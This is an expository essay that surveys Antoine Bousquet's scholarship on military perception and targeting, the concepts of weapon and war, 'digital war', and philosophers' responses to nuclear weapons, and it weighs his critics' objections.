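Bousquet's conclusion follows from these chapters in four steps:

1. Perception and destruction draw together, so that whoever can find a target can usually destroy it.
2. People who might become targets therefore hide.
3. As sensors defeat one disguise after another, the most radical way to hide is to merge with civilian society.
4. Armed forces then search for enemies among civilians, violence can break out almost anywhere, and the line between war and peace erodes.

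Plenty of historical evidence supports the first two steps, while the third is partly inference. Suicide bombers do wear ordinary clothes, and the Russian "little green men" who seized Crimea in 2014 wore no insignia, but Feuer points out that guerrillas hid among civilians long before surveillance drones existed. Mao Zedong compared them to fish in the sea in 1937. Better sensors can't have started the practice, although they may well give more people a reason to adopt it.

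Bousquet's fourth step is mostly a forecast. In *The Eye of War: A Symposium* (2019), his introduction to an online discussion of the book, he placed the new condition "on the horizon". In 2022 he told the Swedish Defence University that this disappearance of war as a clearly bounded conflict was "something we will see more of". His evidence comes mainly from American counterterrorism. Glenn Voelz, whom Mariutti quotes, wrote that the United States carried out its 500th targeted strike away from a battlefield in late 2014. The same year, an American task force on drone policy conceded that words such as "battlefield" and "combatant" no longer had stable meanings. In a policy paper, *The Disappearance of the Battlefield in the War on Terror*, Bousquet argues that targeted killing also undercuts the means of regulating war.

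The war in Ukraine only partly fits Bousquet's forecast. As he would expect, drones have made it extremely dangerous to be seen there. But the two armies still face each other along a front line, and they have mostly responded by digging in, spreading out and jamming each other's equipment rather than disappearing into the civilian population. His forecast seems to suit wars between a powerful state and a much weaker opponent better than wars between two large armies.

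Dan Öberg, who teaches war studies at the Swedish Defence University, thinks sensors and long-range weapons are only part of the explanation. In an extract reproduced in Geographical Imaginations' *The eyes have it…*, he notes that 140,000 men and 400 guns crowded into about three and a half miles at Waterloo. He argues that after this, staff officers increasingly ran battles from far away with manuals, procedures and plans, and that the demand for maps and images came largely from them. In his reply, Bousquet welcomed this argument and linked it to the growing importance of information, which he traced back to the maps Napoleon's staff used for planning.

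### The human place in automated perception

In *Lethal visions*, Bousquet argues that each order of targeting also disciplined the human body. A rifleman has to hold his head and eye in line with the sights, so his body becomes part of the weapon. Later orders rely less on the eye and more on the machine. Bousquet suggests that the process may culminate in laser weapons, which would use light to destroy and could do without the eye entirely. In the book he adds that laser weapons were first used to blind people.

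By the end of the book, Bousquet describes perception as "a process without a subject", though he still sees people as part of the system. He closes with the image of a bombing instructor in a dark tent, who records the movements of aircraft from the picture that a small opening projects inside. The instructor is a target in the exercise and also helps the bombers improve. Bousquet thinks everyone may now be in a similar position, since the same networks employ people and expose them to attack.

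Bousquet sympathises with campaigners who want to restrict or ban autonomous weapons, but he suspects that the popular demand for "meaningful human control" misdiagnoses the problem. If a system has already selected what operators see and guided what they do, their approval may not be very independent. This is a good point, but it doesn't show that human control is useless. A campaigner could accept this and still ask for operators to have more time, better information and a real power to refuse.

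Bousquet developed these arguments between 2017 and 2019 from the history of gunnery, television guidance, drones and the computer vision of the time. They are reasons to ask what an operator can really decide, but they are not evidence about any AI targeting system that armed forces have introduced since. Assessing such a system would require knowing what it shows its operators, how long they have to respond and how often they overrule it.

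### How reviewers received the book

*The Eye of War* won the Science, Technology and Art in International Relations (STAIR) Book Award, presented at the International Studies Association's 2019 convention in Toronto. According to Birkbeck, the judges praised its creativity and its work across disciplines. Reviewers mostly admired its range but had some reservations about how much was new. Feuer noted that Virilio had already linked seeing to weapons in 1989. The reviewer for the arts and science journal *Leonardo* thought Bousquet had built an unfamiliar argument from equipment that was mostly common knowledge.

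Oliver Belcher, a geographer at Durham University, made a more serious objection in Society and Space. He thinks the book is open to a charge of "weak" technological determinism, because it is hard to tell who or what drives the changes. Bousquet writes of "general sociotechnical dispositions" unfolding, and says little about military contractors and their profits. Belcher also wanted more on resistance such as sabotage, which does not fit well under "hiding". For example, Viet Minh fighters cut the telegraph wires linking French outposts in Vietnam, and the Americans, who were helping the French, turned to radio, supplying 3,500 sets in the first year of their aid programme.

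Bousquet rejects determinism in the book, writing that precision targeting was "not the preordained outcome of technological evolution". He treats machines, people and institutions as parts of "assemblages" that change together. This rules out the idea that technology alone drives change, but it doesn't show which part mattered most in a given case. Belcher's example shows that historians can sometimes determine this.

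Feuer also complains that Bousquet spends too little time on what the technology cannot do. In 2015 American forces bombed a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Afghanistan by mistake and killed more than 40 people. Bousquet does call the search for a perfect weapon a "quixotic quest", and Grove (2019), in *A Martial Gaze Conscious of Itself*, defends him by pointing to his attacks on the military's "self-serving claims" about its equipment. But Feuer wanted him to explain why such systems go wrong, and Bousquet gives only a general warning about exaggerated claims.

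Grove is Bousquet's co-author and wrote for the same online discussion, on a blog to which Bousquet had long contributed, so he was not a neutral judge. He still criticised the book for not being dark enough. Bousquet treats the individual as the smallest target, while Grove expects weapons that will one day target parts of the body, or ideas and behaviour. Bousquet agreed with this criticism, and largely agreed with Matthew Ford, now his co-director at AI-WAR. In *Totalising the State through Vision and War* (2019), Ford argued that ever better targeting leads states to concentrate on the next strike at the expense of a political settlement. Bousquet replied that seventeen years of the War on Terror had produced little but failure and disappointment.

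In *Linear Perspective, the Modern Subject, and the Martial Gaze*, the political geographer Katharine Hall (2019) asked Bousquet what anyone could do about these developments. She wrote that his book left no space for politics and overlooked racial violence, which she thinks the history it traces has often helped to drive. Bousquet did not take up the point about race. On politics, he said he had no easy answer and doubted that philosophy or art would stop the trend, since decades of criticism had not. He could point to hiding as an effective response, because no military advantage lasts forever. This is an uncomfortable answer for him, since he also argues that people who hide among civilians bring the surveillance and the violence with them.

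## What does Bousquet say about the nature of war and about nuclear weapons?

Bousquet forecasts in *The Eye of War* that war will lose its clear boundaries. If he is right, scholars can no longer be sure what they are studying when they study war. He worked on this problem with Jairus Grove and Nisha Shah, first for weapons and then for war as a whole. In both cases they decided to stop looking for a definition and instead trace how weapons or war come about. Since then he has written mainly about nuclear weapons and about how the prospect of human extinction changed philosophers' ideas of death and freedom.

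### What counts as a weapon

Bousquet, Grove and Shah (2017) argue in *Becoming weapon* that no human artefact is a weapon in itself, not even a sword or an explosive. It becomes one when people, materials and institutions come together in a way that makes it deadly. This can happen even with things few people would list as weapons, such as passenger aircraft, broken glass and trained dogs.

They contrast the AK-47 rifle with the improvised explosive devices of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The AK-47 has hardly changed in sixty years and accounts for a fifth of the world's estimated 500 million firearms, or about 100 million rifles. The explosive devices had no standard design. Fighters built them from whatever they could find and kept changing them as their opponents developed countermeasures.

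The article introduces a journal issue whose contributors disagree about how much of this people control. Ben Meiches thinks weapons shape what their users want. Katherine Kindervater sees the armed drone as the fulfilment of an old human wish to master the world. Gitte du Plessis argues that microbes make poor weapons because no state can discipline them. Shah argues that the infantry rifle, which causes most deaths in contemporary war, came to seem ordinary because its developers worked towards a kind of injury that armies and lawyers could accept as legitimate.

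International law already reflects part of the argument. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whether a toxic chemical counts as a weapon depends largely on its intended use, because industry needs many of the same substances. But this rule relies on human intention, which the three authors want to make less central. Intention also explains why a sword seems more of a weapon than a broken bottle, since somebody made the sword to hurt people.

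### War without a definition

Tarak Barkawi and Shane Brighton argued in 2011 that the study of war lacked a proper concept of war, and they proposed to build one on fighting. In *Becoming War*, Bousquet, Grove and Shah (2020) agree that the concept is missing but think this attempt will fail, like the others. People define war from the wars they know, and then new kinds of violence appear that do not fit the definition. *Becoming War* lists overseas "contingency operations", paramilitaries who raise money online and assassins working for drug cartels. A scholar with a fixed definition will tend to look for war only where they expect to find it.

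They therefore propose martial empiricism, which starts with the people, objects, routines and feelings that produce organised violence and follows them without deciding in advance where they will lead. The name comes from the "radical empiricism" of the American philosopher William James. James began with particular experiences, treated the relations between things as no less real than the things themselves, and regarded any larger whole as built from its parts. A martial empiricist would likewise begin with recruitment, bullets or fear and see how they combine into a particular war, which may need its own concepts.

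The authors think the existing fields miss this for different reasons. Strategic studies treats war as a tool for reaching political goals, usually a state's, and so overlooks how far war made the state. Since the 1990s, scholars of critical security studies have examined how leaders present things as threats, but they concentrate on language and identity and say almost nothing about combat.

Critical military studies does deal with armed forces, but Bousquet and colleagues object to its most popular concept, militarisation. They counted 78 articles in the field's main journal that used the word between 2015 and mid-2019. Following Alison Howell, they argue that the term implies an earlier society free of military influence, which never existed. They also think many critical scholars are so anxious to condemn war that they stop studying it before they understand how it works. The complaint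 about militarisation is only partly fair, because a country can become more militarised without ever having been free of military influence.

Their weakest argument is against Steven Pinker and Joshua Goldstein, who used statistics to argue that war is in decline. The authors reply that every war is "its own n", meaning that wars differ too much for anyone to add them up. They then suggest that war itself is not what is waning. But that is also a claim about how much war there is, which nobody can support without some kind of count.

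### Mobilisation, design and encounter

The authors suggest three overlapping areas of research. One of these, mobilisation, covers the gathering of people, materials and passions for war. Their main example comes from Ernst Jünger, a German veteran of the First World War, who wrote in the 1930s that in a fully mobilised society even a woman sewing at home would be working at least indirectly for the battlefield. Armed groups mobilise as well as states, and these groups now raise money through crowdfunding sites and informal banks. The authors say research on mobilisation should also include the people who resist it.

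The authors use "design" to mean how people shape the means of war, down to the calibre of a bullet. A rifle has to kill or disable efficiently without causing injuries that law or custom treats as unnecessary, so its designers have to work with an idea of an acceptable death. "Design" also has an older sense of plotting and trickery, which the authors illustrate with Debbie Lisle's study of bomb disposal robots. Advanced armies concentrate on perfecting such machines and forget that an enemy is looking for ways to defeat them.

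Encounter is the experience of war. No legal declaration of who the enemy was can explain why American soldiers in Vietnam came to feel that trees, mosquitoes, shadows and small children were hostile. The authors also retell a story by the French philosopher Michel Serres, who got stuck in a porthole while escaping a fire on a naval ship. Half of his body was freezing and half was burning, and he no longer knew which part was "I". They use the story to argue that danger can remake the person who goes through it. However, the story has no enemy, and a sailor on a burning merchant ship could have felt the same.

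### Can anyone study war without defining it?

The Serres story points to the main objection to martial empiricism, which is that without a definition, a researcher cannot say what belongs to the study of war. The authors accept that a researcher has to start with "a provisional idea of what war is", but they argue that it should stay fuzzy enough to take in new forms of war.

This is a reasonable answer for beginning the research. Biologists can study life without an agreed definition of it because they agree about most cases. The approach works less well for disputed cases. In a footnote, the authors say they use "war", "armed conflict" and "organized and collective violence" interchangeably, which comes close to a definition. Yet their examples of today's armed conflict include "Incel shooters", men who kill out of hatred of women and often act alone. It is hard to see how a lone gunman's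 attack is organised or collective. If war includes such attacks, the authors' claim that people are always "in the middle of war" becomes much easier to make but much less informative.

They also consider the risk that scholars who approach war so openly will be seduced by it. They think the risk is real and worth taking, because people who refuse to look closely at war have little chance of gaining any control over it. Their example of this danger is Jünger, who came to treat war as a kind of redemption.

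### The exchange with Jens Bartelson

The political theorist Jens Bartelson fears that calling war creative makes it seem inevitable. In *War in International Thought*, he traces the long-standing belief that war produces political order. Historians, mapmakers and lawyers used this belief to justify the modern state, which claimed the right to use force on the grounds that it protected people from a primordial war. Bartelson thinks the belief lost its influence after the Second World War and returned with military interventions to build states or spread democracy. He wants people to abandon the belief and take responsibility for war as something humans do.

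*In Defence of Ontogenesis and For a General Ecology of War* (2019) is Bousquet's reply to Bartelson, who, he argues, writes as if war consisted only of the meanings people give it. (Ontogenesis is the process by which something comes into being.) Bousquet's best evidence is from Bartelson's own book, which gives nuclear weapons much of the credit for convincing Western elites that war could no longer serve any constructive purpose. In that case a physical invention changed the idea of war. Fortresses support the same point. Engineers laid out their walls so that the defenders' fields of fire interlocked and enemy guns had less to hit, and Bousquet argues that terrain and the available engineering also shaped how rulers imagined their territory.

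Bousquet would keep the idea that war has creative power, but attribute that power to people, objects and surroundings together, in what he calls a general ecology of war. He refuses to define war, and argues that if nobody knows what war is in general, scholars cannot use "war" as a ready-made explanation and have to show which particular processes led to a result.

On Bartelson's worry about responsibility, Bousquet says that people do have agency over war, but that it always depends on their circumstances and the things they work with. He adds that pacifist ideas have long existed without ending war, and hopes that patient study of what holds war together will show people how to build peace. He offers no example of this, so his proposal has no better record than the pacifism he doubts. He also concedes that he and Bartelson start from philosophical positions that neither can prove.

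### The trouble with "digital war"

Bousquet was much stricter about the word "digital". In *Researching "Digital War"*, an article for the first issue of the journal *Digital War*, Bousquet (2020) argued that the word could not mark out the new field. Digital machines handle separate values, usually ones and zeros, while analogue machines work with continuous quantities such as a varying electric current. Plenty of military computing was analogue. Electronic analogue computers remained faster and more accurate than digital ones for some large problems into the 1970s, and engineers used them in the Apollo space programme.

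Bousquet can consistently demand precision about "digital" and refuse it for "war", because "digital" has an exact technical meaning and "war" does not. People ignore that meaning when they use "digital" for anything connected with computers. Bousquet was willing to keep the word as a convenient shorthand, but he was mainly concerned that loose language goes with a poor knowledge of the machines and their history. He suggested that analogue computing might be about to revive, and that the higher ambitions for AI might depend on it. That suggestion now looks doubtful, since AI has advanced very quickly on digital chips, but his point about the word "digital" does not depend on it.

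The history matters because war also shaped computing. Governments paid for early computers to break codes, calculate artillery tables and solve the physics of nuclear weapons. Commercial firms have taken the lead only in the last few decades. Bousquet thinks scholars who forget this exaggerate how new their subject is, and he accuses many of them of "drone fetishism". A drone combines older technologies of flight, remote control, positioning and guided bombs. Most objections to drones, such as the lack of risk to the attacker and the blurring of war and assassination, apply equally to cruise missiles and special forces raids. He also notes that the changes in warfare since the Cold War look small beside those between 1914 and 1945.

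### Five thinkers and the atomic bomb

Bousquet's early article "Time zero" (2006) was about the 1945 bombing of Hiroshima, September 11 and "apocalyptic revelations in historical consciousness", judging by its full title in Birkbeck's list of his publications. In *Nuclear existentialism* (2024), he returned to the early nuclear age to ask how philosophers had responded to the bomb.

Existentialists asked how people can find meaning once they stop believing that God or reason guarantees it. Many of them thought that a person who honestly faces death can live more freely. Nuclear weapons raised the same question for the whole species. Bousquet groups five thinkers under the name nuclear existentialism, although their ties to existentialism varied and one of them, Günther Anders, rejected it.

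Albert Camus responded first, in an unsigned editorial two days after Hiroshima. He wrote that humanity now had to choose between "hell and reason". By 1948 he was more suspicious of reason, and contrasted the ancient Greeks, who set limits on it, with modern Europeans, who recognised none. Jean-Paul Sartre argued in October 1945 that humanity now possessed its own death. Because people could destroy themselves, they would have to choose every day to go on living, which he thought made their freedom purer. According to Bousquet, species suicide became conceivable only later, with the thermonuclear bomb, which was a thousand times more powerful than the atomic bomb, and the large arsenals of the 1960s.

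The German philosopher Karl Jaspers gave the fullest account in *The Future of Mankind* (1958). He expected deterrence to fail sooner or later, and thought that new institutions would not last unless individuals first changed inwardly. He distinguished the intellect, which scientists and strategists use to calculate, from reason, which involves the whole person and makes moral demands. He wanted to increase people's fear of the bomb to bring them to reason. But survival was not his highest value, and he refused to accept totalitarian rule in order to avoid nuclear war, because he thought a life without freedom was not truly human.

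Hans Morgenthau, one of the founders of realism in IR, supported American development of the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s and considered how to fight a limited nuclear war. In the following decade he called nuclear weapons instruments of "suicide and genocide" and favoured world government. Like other scholars, Bousquet thinks reading Jaspers probably helped to change Morgenthau's mind. Morgenthau reviewed Jaspers's book with great admiration in 1961, and a few months later wrote his own essay on death in the nuclear age. He argued that people without religious faith can still give their death meaning by sacrificing themselves for a cause or by leaving something behind that others will remember. A nuclear war would make both impossible, since it would kill millions indiscriminately and leave no society to remember anyone.

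Anders saw the basic problem as a gap between what people can make and what they can imagine. Someone who would shrink from killing a few people can help prepare the deaths of a hundred thousand without feeling much, especially in an organisation where each worker sees only a small part of the task. In 1959 he began writing to Claude Eatherly, a pilot who had taken part in the Hiroshima mission and was later in and out of psychiatric hospitals. Anders told him that his guilt was a sign of moral health. He wanted everyone to learn to be more afraid, and urged his readers to "frighten thy neighbour as thyself".

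### Why Bousquet doubts that fear leads to freedom

Bousquet agrees with these thinkers that only a profound change in how people live together can avert catastrophe or keep postponing it, but he doubts the change will happen the way they expect. Governments already use the fear of nuclear war to justify deterrence, so more fear may strengthen the case for keeping the weapons. People who feel certain that they could die at any moment and cannot prevent it may also become fatalistic or stop thinking about the danger. The philosophers' warnings did not bring about the awakening they hoped for during the Cold War, and Bousquet thinks public denial may be even deeper today.

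He is right about the great awakening, but fear has sometimes had more modest results. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their leaders and agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Fear was probably one reason they took these steps, which didn't require anyone to reach a higher state of freedom.

Bousquet sees a related problem in Jaspers and Morgenthau's focus on the individual. They expected political change to begin in people's minds, but he says they never explained how private conversions would add up to a different world order.

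He also objects to the role the bomb plays in the nuclear existentialists' view of history. Enlightenment thinkers had promised that reason would make people free, but it had produced a weapon that could kill them all. Bousquet argues that the nuclear existentialists preserved the promise by treating the bomb as a test that humanity needed in order to mature. This argument depends partly on his own interpretation, since Jaspers insisted that the future was open and, as Bousquet admits, Jaspers never said outright that the bomb was historically necessary.

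### What he takes from Levinas

Bousquet finds an alternative in Emmanuel Levinas, a French philosopher who spent part of the Second World War in a German prison camp. Levinas thought Western philosophers had put the freedom of the self first and treated other people as obstacles to it. He began instead with responsibility to the other person. Nobody can experience their own death, so people learn what death is from the deaths of others. Fear for other people, including enemies, should therefore guide them.

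Applied to the bomb, this makes the most important question what each person owes to everyone who might be killed, rather than Morgenthau's question of whether an individual's death would still have meaning if nobody survived to remember it. Bousquet concludes that people should neither try to use nuclear forces for geopolitical ends nor treat disaster as fate. This is hard to reconcile with nuclear deterrence, in which a government protects its own population by threatening another.

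Levinas wrote little about nuclear weapons, and Bousquet does not claim to find a policy in his work. The alternative is open to one of Bousquet's own objections, since responsibility felt face to face is no easier to turn into a treaty than private fear is, and he does not explain how it would change what governments do. Still, he has moved some way from the position he took with Grove and Shah in *Becoming War*. They also opened that paper with Levinas, but deliberately set his ethics aside to stay with the experience of war. Four years later, the ethics was what Bousquet most wanted from Levinas.

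Bousquet has been working on a book about nuclear weapons. In 2022 he told the Swedish Defence University that he shared the project with a colleague in Hawaii, whom the profile does not name, and that it included going back to the first nuclear strategies of the Cold War. By May 2024 he was describing it to E-International Relations as a monograph on nuclear weapons "as an event in thought", covering strategy, politics and ethics as well as philosophy, and he did not mention a co-author. The book does not seem to have come out yet.
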